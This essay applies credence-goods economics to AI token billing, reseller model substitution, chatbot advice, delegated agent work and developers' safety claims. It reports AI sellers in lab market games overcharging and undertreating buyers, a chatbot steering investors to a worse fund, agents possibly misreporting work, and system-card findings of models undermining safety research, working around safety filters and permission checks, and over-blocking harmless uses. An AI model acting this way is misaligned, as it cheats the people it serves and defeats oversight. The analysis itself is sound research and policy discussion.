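# Credence goods in AI: services and safety claims that buyers cannot check

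## What a credence good is and how its sellers can cheat

A credence good is a good or service that the buyer cannot judge even after using it, either for its quality or for its fit to the buyer's need. Car repair is the usual example. A noisy car may come back from the garage quiet, but its owner still cannot tell whether it needed the new part on the bill. Medical treatment and taxi rides through an unfamiliar city are also credence goods. So are several things that AI companies sell or promise: a chatbot's advice, model use billed by the token (a piece of text, often part of a word), the work of an AI agent that nobody watches, and the assurance that a model passed safety tests before its release.

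A credence good is one that a buyer cannot judge even after buying and trying it. The economists Darby and Karni coined the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), extending Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification of search goods and experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, but has to buy and try an experience good, such as wine, to judge it.

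The term has since taken on two senses, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). In the first, which covers repairs and medicine, buyers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether the problem has gone. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food, tuna caught without harming dolphins, or electricity from a low-emission plant. A seller's statement about such a hidden property is a credence claim. A patient who is still ill has learned something about the doctor, but eating the food will not reveal that an organic label is false. AI advice is mostly like a repair, since bad code tends to crash and some bad advice fails visibly. A developer's claim to have made a model safe is mostly like the organic label, and economists' market theory for repairs and medicine fits it less well.

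### Three ways to cheat

In that theory the seller is an "expert", who both diagnoses what the buyer needs and supplies it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a leaking radiator. Undertreatment is changing only a gasket when the radiator needs replacing, so the leak soon returns. Overtreatment is fitting a new radiator when a gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is fitting a gasket and billing for a radiator. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to expert, unless fear of it leads buyers to delay or avoid repairs.

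*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out four possible cases: a minor or a serious problem, met with a cheap or an expensive treatment. With a car repair, the car runs again in three of the four cases, and the owner is content but can't tell which of the three occurred. In the fourth case, undertreatment, a serious problem gets the cheap treatment and the car still doesn't run, so the owner finds out what the car needed and what the mechanic did.

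Sellers also substitute one kind of cheating for another. If nobody can see the work, an expert has no reason to overtreat, because billing for a radiator without fitting one brings in the same money at lower cost. Overtreatment becomes worthwhile for the expert once the buyer can check which part was fitted.

### Why competition leaves some fraud in place

Darby and Karni argued that competition from honest sellers does not completely drive out cheats. As Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the argument in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the expert knows what the buyer needs and the buyer does not. It is also cheaper to diagnose and repair in one go, or in Darby and Karni's words, "while the transmission or belly is open to see what is wrong". A buyer who doubts the diagnosis must therefore pay for a second one. Each unneeded service adds profit if the buyer accepts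 it but raises the chance that the buyer goes elsewhere, so the expert adds services until any more would bring no further expected profit. As long as second opinions cost something, the expert will recommend some services the buyer does not need.

How an expert can gain from cheating depends partly on how busy the expert is. A garage gains from doing unnecessary repairs when its mechanics are idle but not when customers are queuing, although it can still bill for work it never did. Chiu and Karni modeled this with two suppliers who charge the same hourly price and customers who learn the length of each queue only on arrival. They found no equilibrium without fraud. In Karni's *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets* (2022), customers have a regular dentist or garage and leave if a second opinion exposes a false prescription. The prospect of losing them reduces fraud somewhat but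 does not eliminate it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer criticize the 1973 account for taking prices as given. Experts who set their own prices can use them to show buyers that cheating would not be profitable.

### When prices alone keep an expert honest

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts post their prices before they see the buyer, and buyers infer from those prices what the expert would gain from each treatment. Honest prices emerge if buyers are equally likely to have a serious problem and value a solution equally, if they are committed to the expert once diagnosed, and if either liability or verifiability holds. Liability here means a rule that the expert must supply enough to solve the problem, which is narrower than the legal sense of paying for harm. Verifiability means that the buyer can see and prove which service the expert supplied, though not whether it was necessary.

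Verifiability rules out overcharging, but an expert will still always recommend whichever treatment earns more profit, whether it is the expensive one or the cheap one. The expert loses this incentive only when the markup, or profit, is the same on both. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert recommends the treatment the buyer needs. Buyers will pay more for honest treatment than for the same recommendation given to everyone, so prices with equal markups are also the most profitable to post.

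Under liability, the expert cannot undertreat and has no reason to overtreat a buyer who cannot see the work. But if the two treatments have different prices, the expert will always charge the higher one. Buyers know this and look only at the higher price, so there is in effect one price, and the expert keeps costs down by supplying the cheapest treatment that works. If both safeguards hold, overtreatment is prevented as long as the expensive treatment has no larger markup than the cheap one.

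The condition that buyers be alike matters when an expert has market power. If buyers differ, such an expert can sell a careful diagnosis at a high price to those who probably have a minor problem, and sell everyone else the expensive treatment at a discount with no real diagnosis, even though some of them don't need it. Competition prevents this.

Commitment matters mainly under liability. With one price for everything, buyers with minor problems subsidise those with serious ones. If second opinions cost little, a rival can offer only minor repairs at a lower price and take the profitable customers. Buyers with serious problems then pay for two diagnoses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar pattern in car repair, where some owners try a backyard garage before going to the certified dealer. Under verifiability, prices can stay close to costs, so there is no subsidy for a rival to exploit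 and the result holds without commitment. Later theory described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer weakens this result. It assumes that solving a serious problem is worth more than solving a minor one and that buyers may refuse a recommendation. If serious problems are common enough, sellers under verifiability then profit most by overtreating everybody.

Without either safeguard, the expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Buyers go to the expert only if the chance that the cheap treatment will work is worth the price.

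### One market under three rules

In Dulleck and colleagues' setup, a solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Serious and minor problems are equally likely. The expensive treatment solves either kind and costs the expert 6, while the cheap one solves only minor problems and costs 2. Anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers. Four experts compete for four buyers, and one expert can serve several buyers.

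Suppose there is no safeguard. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and a buyer who gets 1.6 by not buying will pay at most 3.4. Rounded down to a whole number, the price is 3. The buyer gets 2 on average, the expert earns 1 per customer, and every serious problem goes unsolved. An expert with only one customer would do better to stay out, so this market exists only because competition lets one expert attract several customers.

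If the buyer can verify which treatment was supplied, prices of 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earn the expert 1 on either. The expert then solves every problem, and the buyer pays 5 on average and keeps 5. This result depends on the two treatments being equally profitable. At prices of 3 and 6, the expert earns nothing on the expensive treatment and supplies the cheap one to everybody, so the buyer can expect to keep only 2. At 3 and 8, the expensive treatment is more profitable, so every buyer gets it and again keeps only 2.

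If liability replaces verifiability, the market settles on a single price of 5. The expert spends 4 on average and so makes an average profit of 1, gaining 3 on each minor problem and losing 1 on each serious one. The buyer keeps 5.

| Rule | Price with competition | Treatment supplied | Buyer gets | Expert earns per customer | Price without competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3 | always the cheap one | 2 | 1 | no trade |
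| Verifiability | 3 and 7 | the one the buyer needs | 5 | 1 | 6 and 10 |
| Liability | 5 | the one the buyer needs | 5 | 1 | 8 |

These are the most likely prices. In the equilibrium each expert randomises and posts a higher price about one time in six. The expert's profit of 1 is also partly due to prices being whole numbers. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, prices can take any value and experts give up no outside income by trading, so competition pushes profit to zero, and the prices would be 2 and 6 under verifiability and 4 under liability. Without competition, the expert takes most of the gain and the buyer keeps 2 under either safeguard.

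### The same market with real people

Dulleck and colleagues then had 936 undergraduates play this market for money. Researchers have since run the game with AI models as sellers. In each group of eight, four students sold and four bought, over 16 rounds. The experimenters imposed liability by preventing sellers from undertreating, and verifiability by preventing them from billing for a treatment they had not provided. They tested every combination of these two rules and two market conditions, reputation and competition, which made sixteen versions of the game. With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. With competition, they saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them. The table gives results for the eight versions without reputation. "Gains realised" is what the players earned above the value of staying out, as a share of the most they could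 have earned.

| Rule | Trade | Serious problems undertreated | Gains realised | Gains realised with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45% | 53% | 18% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% | 88% |

In theory, verifiability and liability should be equally effective. In the laboratory, liability accounted for nearly all of the effect, and verifiability without competition had none. Under verifiability, only about 4 percent of the prices sellers posted had equal markups. Sellers most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices reward undertreatment, because the seller earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. They still look fair, because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 on average.

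Even when sellers posted prices with equal markups, they overtreated 40 percent of the buyers with minor problems. The most common such prices, 4 and 8, may explain why. The seller earns 2 under either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 after honest treatment and 2 after overtreatment. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore overtreat to close the gap without losing money. The theory had assumed that sellers who earn the same either way would treat buyers honestly, but some did not. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report follow-up work that attributes the failure of verifiability to this mix of motives among sellers. Liability is more reliable because it leaves a spiteful seller no way to hurt the buyer without losing money.

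The mix of motives also did some good. Trade continued even with no safeguard and no competition, although theory predicted that it would stop, and 27 percent of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Buyers in that market still averaged only 1.00, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out.

Reputation made a difference only where buyers had no other protection. There it raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of the cases where it was possible, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Buyers could see only their own history with a seller, and Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public records would do more. Competition lowered prices by about two units and attracted more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest overall. It did improve results under verifiability, where the gains realised reached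 46 percent once reputation was added, about half of what liability achieved.

The liability figures can't be applied directly to courts, because liability in the experiment made undertreatment impossible. Outside the experiment, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, a bad repair may hold for months, a good one may fail because the owner neglected the car, and a patient can stay ill after faultless treatment. Diagnosis in the experiment was also free and always correct, and sellers set their own prices. Overtreatment was rare under those conditions, at 6 percent or less without competition or reputation. Dulleck and colleagues expect more of it in medicine, where outsiders often fix the fees, diagnosis is uncertain, and the risk of being sued for undertreatment gives doctors a reason to overtreat.

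Field evidence supports them on this. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He was a man in his twenties who brought a recent X-ray, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. Fifty of the dentists, or 28 percent, recommended treatment anyway. The count alone doesn't show whether they were dishonest or overcautious. But the researchers also varied how well-off the patient appeared, and on standard visits he got more unnecessary recommendations when he seemed poorer, which is hard to explain as caution about his teeth. Dentists with shorter waiting times also recommended more treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues' 2017 working paper treats short waits as a sign of excess capacity, which fits Darby and Karni's point about idle garages.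 This evidence is weaker than the effect of status, because nobody assigned the waiting times at random and bad dentists may have few patients for other reasons.

Experts also charge more when someone other than the customer is paying. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment with Austrian computer repair shops in which the average bill was about 70 euros, but more than 80 percent higher when the shop heard that an insurer would cover it. Most of the difference came from unneeded parts and padded working hours. In Athens, taxi drivers overcharged 37 percent of passengers who mentioned their employer would reimburse the fare, compared with 20 percent of ordinary passengers.

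Much of the trouble arises because the seller also makes the diagnosis, so an obvious remedy is to separate the two roles. In one laboratory study in the same survey, one player diagnosed as a physician and another provided the treatment. Overtreatment fell by 26 percent, but undertreatment rose by 19 percent, and the overall efficiency gain of 5 percent was too small to distinguish from chance.

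## Checking AI advice, metered use and the work of AI agents

### Metered use

A company that sells AI by the token is much like a garage that both diagnoses and repairs, because its model determines how much text a question needs and also produces the text the company bills for. The company can therefore cheat in all three ways. Billing for tokens the model never produced is overcharging. Serving a cheaper model than the buyer ordered is undertreatment. Padding answers is overtreatment, because the buyer receives the extra words but gains nothing from them.

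Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and most large providers charge for this work but show the buyer at most a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a model used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens to produce an answer of a few hundred tokens.

Even a buyer who can see the full answer cannot work out how many tokens the model used, because the same word can be split into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a fixed price per token therefore gives providers an incentive to overstate the count. They prove that, among schemes that price each token separately and add up the prices, only those that charge in proportion to the number of characters remove this incentive. A buyer can count the characters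 in a visible answer, and the count stays the same however the words are split. The provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so it would profit more from some words than from others, but it could set the price to keep its average profit margin. Pricing by character would not discourage padding, because longer answers also have more characters. Buyers also could not count the characters in hidden reasoning.

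*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes instead that the provider sign a receipt for each request and that an auditor match the receipts to the charges. Receipts add less than a tenth of a second per request, and in tests the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to get a false claim past it. The receipts give buyers verifiability but do not stop padding, and they work only if the provider agrees to issue them.

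Most of the evidence of what providers have actually done concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three closely. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 gave answers whose statistical fingerprint did not match the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

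A failed fingerprint is evidence of substitution but not proof, because a misconfigured service can also send requests to the wrong model (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026). Bills can also be wrong. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial gateways that found deviations of up to 62.8 percent. None of these studies caught a model developer cheating on its own service, but Zhang and colleagues would not have noticed such cheating because they used the developers' services as their standard of comparison.

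A buyer can test whether a reseller is supplying the model it claims for a few cents. Models asked to pick a number or a colour at random tend to favour certain options, and those options differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, put five such questions to a service 50 times each and compare the spread of answers with a stored record from a trusted source. For the four models they priced, the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. That average covers 15 substitutes for every honest service, so it gives little information about the rate of false alarms, which the test is designed to hold at 5 percent. Hidden instructions added by the reseller can also trigger an alarm when the model is genuine. A reseller that recognises the questions can evade the test by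 sending them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

Compressed copies of the right model are cheaper to run and harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Miao and colleagues' benchmark of 16 models did not pair any model with its compressed version. Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities a model assigns to each token, but several providers do not release them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which model is running, but this also requires the provider's cooperation.

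Chen and colleagues devised an audit that detects padding without a trusted copy of the model. The auditor asks 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. Normally the second answer is much longer, but if the service already pads its answers, the request adds little length. They tested the audit on four open models that they had altered to pad, in some cases making answers more than ten times longer with little loss of accuracy. The audit flagged padding 85.1 percent of the time, averaged over padding rates from none of the answers to all of them. With 50 questions, detection rose to 94.4 percent. False alarms averaged below 2 percent, but reached 7.3 percent for one model after the researchers added the harmless instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

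The same audit flagged seven of 15 live resellers. Chen and colleagues do not call this proof, since they could not see what was running behind those services. The resellers may also be innocent, because newer models may respond less to a request for length. All seven advertised models of the GPT-5 generation, while the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. A buyer who gets such a result can repeat the audit on the developer's own service before accusing anyone, and set a spending cap to limit the loss in the meantime.

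### Advice

A buyer can read advice in full and still not know whether it is right. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which a total of 288 people judged short answers to British legal questions, written by lawyers or ChatGPT-4o. In the first, people rated on a nine-point scale how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who did not know the source gave the chatbot 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74, while those who did know rated the two about equally. The second experiment repeated the test without naming the source, and people again preferred the chatbot, by 7.08 to 6.82. In the third, people tried to tell the two apart and scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5, according to the researchers' summary, republished by Stuff.

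The gaps are small, and the ratings measure confidence, not accuracy. The difference matters in one question, where a council had told someone to put up a plain timber fence instead of a metal one. The chatbot advised complying. The lawyer explained that planning rules normally limit a fence's height, not its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A person who followed the chatbot would have a sound timber fence and might never learn that the metal one was allowed.

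Poor legal advice of this kind is a mistake, but a seller can also instruct a chatbot to mislead. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same index. One took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3 percent. For payments of 100 units, the first fund leaves 89.2 units of each payment and the second leaves 91.2, before market gains or losses, which are the same for both. For payments below about 67 units, the first fund is better. There was therefore always a right answer, but finding it took some arithmetic.

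Without advice, 64 percent of investors chose the better fund. The share rose to 87 percent when a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted that fund and fell to 34 percent when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers, who earned a commission if they persuaded the investor, had less effect, with shares of 80 and 49 percent respectively. Telling other investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice made no significant difference. This warning was limited, though, because investors were not told which fund would earn the bonus.

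People using a chatbot may not identify medical conditions as well as the chatbot does alone. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Three chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of medical cases, but people using them did so in under 35 percent, no better than people using their usual sources.

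### AI sellers in the market game

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put AI sellers into the market game from the 2011 experiment, with the same costs and payoffs but only one round. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, playing on behalf of a human who kept its earnings. Its instructions were to earn as much as possible.

Without safeguards, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, and 44 to 50 percent approached an AI seller, depending on what data the AI had received. Buyers were right to be cautious, since about 30 percent of the human sellers set out to cheat at least one buyer, and the AI gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Under liability, about 78 percent of buyers approached the seller, whether human or AI.

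The table compares human sellers with an AI that was given only the instructions. Efficiency is the total income of buyers and sellers as a share of the most they could have earned. It includes what buyers get by staying out, so the figures cannot be compared with the "gains realised" of the 2011 experiment. The income columns show how much more or less each group of four earned than in the human market.

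| Rule | Efficiency, human sellers | Efficiency, AI sellers | Buyers' income with AI | Sellers' income with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.61 | 0.37 | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| Verifiability | 0.65 | 0.39 | −4.6 | +0.5 |
| Liability | 0.84 | 0.84 | −3.3 | +6.6 |

Liability closed the efficiency gap but left buyers worse off, because the AI charged 8 where theory predicts a competitive price of 5. But after the AI received records of simulated markets between AIs, it charged 6 under liability, and buyers did better than with human sellers.

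The comparison with human sellers is unfair to the AI in one respect, because only the AI was told to be selfish. But the same model also tended to cheat in separate simulations where Erlei gave it no goal.

One result weakens the case for relying on prices. When the AI was given records of human markets and buyers could verify which treatment they received, it set prices of 4 and 8, with the same markup on both treatments. Buyers approached it as often as human sellers. It undertreated every buyer with a serious problem, although treating them honestly would not have reduced its profit.

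Disclosing the AI's goal helped much more. In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. In half the versions of the game, they could also choose its goal, such as maximising the seller's income or the combined income of seller and buyer. An AI that maximises combined income has no reason to undertreat, because an unsolved problem lowers the total, but it may still overcharge.

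Even without safeguards, 80 percent of buyers approached a seller when they could see the chosen goals, compared with 66 percent when they could not, and efficiency was 0.74 instead of 0.52. The share of buyers who picked an AI with a selfish goal fell from 53 to 11 percent, and the share who picked one with the combined goal rose from 20 to 58 percent. When every AI had a selfish goal, disclosure only reduced the share of buyers who approached a seller, from 70 to 56 percent.

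Disclosure had an effect here but not in the fund experiment, perhaps because Erlei's buyers saw the AI's actual instruction and could go to a rival. They could also trust the instruction because the experimenter supplied it. Outside the laboratory, a company's statement about what it has told its AI to do is another claim that buyers cannot check.

In a one-round game, a seller cannot earn or lose a reputation. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the game for 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Falling prices drew most buyers into the market, but sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about fairness or combined income. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, undertreatment and overcharging often fell slightly while overtreatment rose, and welfare did not change consistently.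 Verifiability was no better than having no safeguard. The AI buyers looked at how low prices were and ignored which treatment earned the seller more, so they missed the warning in unequal markups.

Each version of the repeated market ran only 15 times, and both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The studies do suggest that someone who sends an agent to shop for expert services should tell it to look at more than the price.

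### Work delegated to agents

An agent that works alone for hours returns a result and an account of how it did the work. The buyer may be able to judge the result, but often has to rely on the agent's account to tell whether it ran the tests it reports or took a shortcut. Leaving the work undone is undertreatment, and charging for it as if it were complete is overcharging.

If an agent reports that it has made a program run twice as fast, a buyer can find out whether that is true by timing the program, but not just by reading the report.

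When no such simple measure exists, the buyer can redo a random sample of the work. Suppose that redoing a job always exposes cheating. If an agent cheats on 8 percent of jobs, a sample of 20 has about an 81 percent chance of catching it. If it cheats on 1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent, so a clean sample of that size cannot show that an agent never cheats. Buyers can also pay only for success if they can define it in advance, as with code that must pass tests the agent can neither see nor change. This arrangement comes close to the liability rule of the market game.

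### AI as a second opinion

Darby and Karni argued that fraud survives because second opinions are costly, but one from a chatbot is almost free and can be good. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini which fund was better without telling it to promote either, it chose correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 trials. An investor who showed the fees to an independent chatbot would probably have learned that the bank's chatbot was promoting the wrong fund.

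Repairs are harder for a chatbot to assess, because it has only the customer's description, while the mechanic can inspect the machine. The best evidence on customers who arrive with their own diagnosis comes from *Credence Goods Markets, Online Information and Repair Prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), a field experiment with computer repair shops. Customers who named the fault correctly paid no less than those who offered no diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis more than doubled the price. Online ratings did help customers find cheaper repairs. Ratings may work better because a bad one loses a shop future business, while a diagnosis only shows the shop what the customer is prepared to believe. Erlei describes a laboratory study by Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2021) in which better-informed consumers raised overall welfare, but those at high risk lost money.

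No field experiment appears to have tested whether human experts cheat less when a customer arrives with an AI's diagnosis. Until one does, customers have more reason to trust a chatbot's second opinion on a subject such as fund fees, where it has all the relevant facts, than on a car fault that only the mechanic has examined.

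## Judging a developer's safety or fairness claim

A company that licenses a model can't check its safety as easily as an investor can check a fund's fees by showing them to a second chatbot. The company relies largely on what the developer has published, but it can break the developer's claim into parts and see how much of it is supported by evidence.

### The test, the result and the promise

Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards, which are technical reports on how they tested a model and what they found. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the AI developer Anthropic called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developer intends. Despite its name, the audit is a test Anthropic runs on its own models.

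According to the sentence, Anthropic ran the audit and Opus 5 scored better than three earlier models. The sentence also encourages readers to expect good behaviour from Opus 5 in use, without explicitly promising it. Checking each of these three points requires different access.

| Part of the claim | In this sentence | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The developer ran its audit on Opus 5 | An outside examiner | The test records, and proof that the tested version is the one on sale |
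| Result | Opus 5 scored better than earlier models | An outside examiner | The test questions, the scoring rules and all the results, including bad ones |
| Promise | Opus 5 will behave well in use | The developer, or a regulator with access to its records | Records of real use and reports of incidents |

A researcher with an ordinary paid account could run similar tests, but not the same ones. The result also ranks Opus 5 only against the company's own models, so a model could top that list and still misbehave often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit.

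Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card for the previous versions in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on internal tools, private scoring methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

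An outsider with more access than a customer can find things that no customer could. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using versions with some or all of the safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of dangerous requests that the model always refused when its full safeguards were on, so a customer testing the finished product would have seen only refusals. But when OpenAI turned off the separate filters around an early version, the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

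This way of breaking claims down goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of a workshop of academics, AI companies and civil-society groups. It urged developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. ("Verifiable" here means checkable in general, a broader sense than in the market game.) Its method comes from nuclear and aviation safety, where engineers separate a claim from the evidence for it and from the argument that connects the two.

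Anthropic's sentence omits the argument for why a good score on an automated test should lead anyone to expect good behaviour in millions of conversations. That argument wouldn't fit in a single sentence, and the September card does have a section on the audit's possible blind spots. But a buyer who reads only the headline gets the evidence and the implied promise without the argument that connects them.

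*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledges that the method is limited because narrow properties are easier to check but people mostly care about broad ones. It is much easier for a developer to show that a model refused 1,000 particular requests than to show that it is safe.

### Where the credence-goods model stops fitting

In economists' models of credence goods, the expert knows what the buyer needs, but an AI developer may not know whether its own model is safe. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also said that a test of its model's ability to run a harmful influence campaign was inconclusive, because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated targets instead of people.

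A rule against lying does little to prevent false claims that a developer sincerely believes. But even a mistaken developer knows which tests it ran, which it skipped and which results it left out. It also decides how hard to look for problems, and it has a reason not to look very hard if bad results would delay a release. The buyer therefore still lacks information that the developer has, about the evidence as much as about the product.

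In the market game, the buyer bears the loss from a bad treatment and can respond by staying away. An unsafe model can also hurt people who bought nothing, such as the victims of a fraud or cyberattack carried out with it. Equal markups don't protect these people. Some buyers do care about harm to others, which is why they pay extra for dolphin-safe tuna, and the label is still a credence claim. But such buyers may pay for less protection than the people at risk would want.

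Legal liability works only if someone notices a failure, traces it to the product and finds a seller who can pay. If a chatbot persuades a patient not to take a medicine and the patient dies, the family may never connect the death with the chatbot. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the developer owns, in which case liability would deter the developer too little. One answer is for regulators to penalize companies that advertise safety without evidence, which they can do before anyone gets hurt.

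A mechanic also diagnoses each car separately, while a developer tests a model once and sells it to everyone, so there is no individual recommendation to distort. Skimping on safety tests loosely resembles undertreatment, and blocking harmless requests loosely resembles overtreatment. Anthropic expects the filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". But the developer makes these choices for all its customers at once, so the theory of what a seller earns on each treatment does little to explain them.

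A good independent test of a model helps everyone who uses that version, whereas a second opinion on a car helps only its owner. Thousands of customers can also share the cost of the test, which makes it much less of an obstacle. Someone still has to pay, though, and each customer would prefer that others did.

Buyers can eventually learn about some safety properties because users post tricks that get around safeguards, researchers publish test results, and accidents make the news. A claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request is close to an experience good, because a buyer can try it. Rare failures are much harder to detect. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. If a failure occurs at a rate of one in 10,000 responses, an outsider testing at random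 would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Most of these objections apply to the repair-shop sense of a credence good, not to the claimed-property sense, which requires only that a seller assert something buyers cannot observe. Developers' safety and fairness claims are therefore better compared to claims about organic food, where buyers rely on inspection, certification and penalties for false labels. An inspector can certify how a farmer grew the food, and can likewise confirm that an AI developer ran certain tests. But the farmer knows whether he sprayed the food, while the developer may not know whether passing the tests makes the model safe.

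### Ethics washing and safety-washing

A company is ethics washing when it advertises ethical principles or projects to look responsible but doesn't let them affect what it does. It is safety-washing when it presents its products or research as safer than it has reason to believe. By 2020, critics were accusing AI developers of ethics washing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says this was partly because ethics principles were not binding and outsiders often could not tell whether a developer followed them.

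A sincere developer with weak evidence and a cynical one may publish the same claim, so how they respond to a bad test result is more informative than the claim itself. A sincere developer changes the claim, fixes the model or delays the release, whereas a claim that stays the same whatever the tests find is advertising. The wording can help too, since others can prove that a company broke a promise to follow a published data policy, but not that it broke a promise to act in society's interests.

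Simula's review of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how hard the line is to draw. The card included a finding by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Simula objected that the card reported these results without emphasis beneath a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

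But the reviewers could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the results. They also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors on some points. Anthropic's handling of the results therefore looks more like flattering presentation than concealment. The September card was more direct, describing Mythos 5.1 in its opening summary as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

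Simula also found that Anthropic had added, without explicitly telling users, a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks. This is harder to excuse. There may be good safety reasons for such a measure, but a customer who pays for the full model and unknowingly gets less has a legitimate complaint.

### New York City's bias audits

A government can make fairness claims more meaningful by requiring companies to run a particular test and publish the result. New York City did this in July 2023 with Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) describes as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people.

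The audit compares how often a tool favours people of different races and sexes. Suppose the tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below the 80 percent threshold that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The audit does not cover disability or age, or test whether the tool picks good workers.

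Few employers have published their audits or the notices that tell applicants about the tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study in which students searched the websites of 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 14 audits and 12 notices. Most of the published audits met the rule of thumb, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have the most to gain from not posting them.

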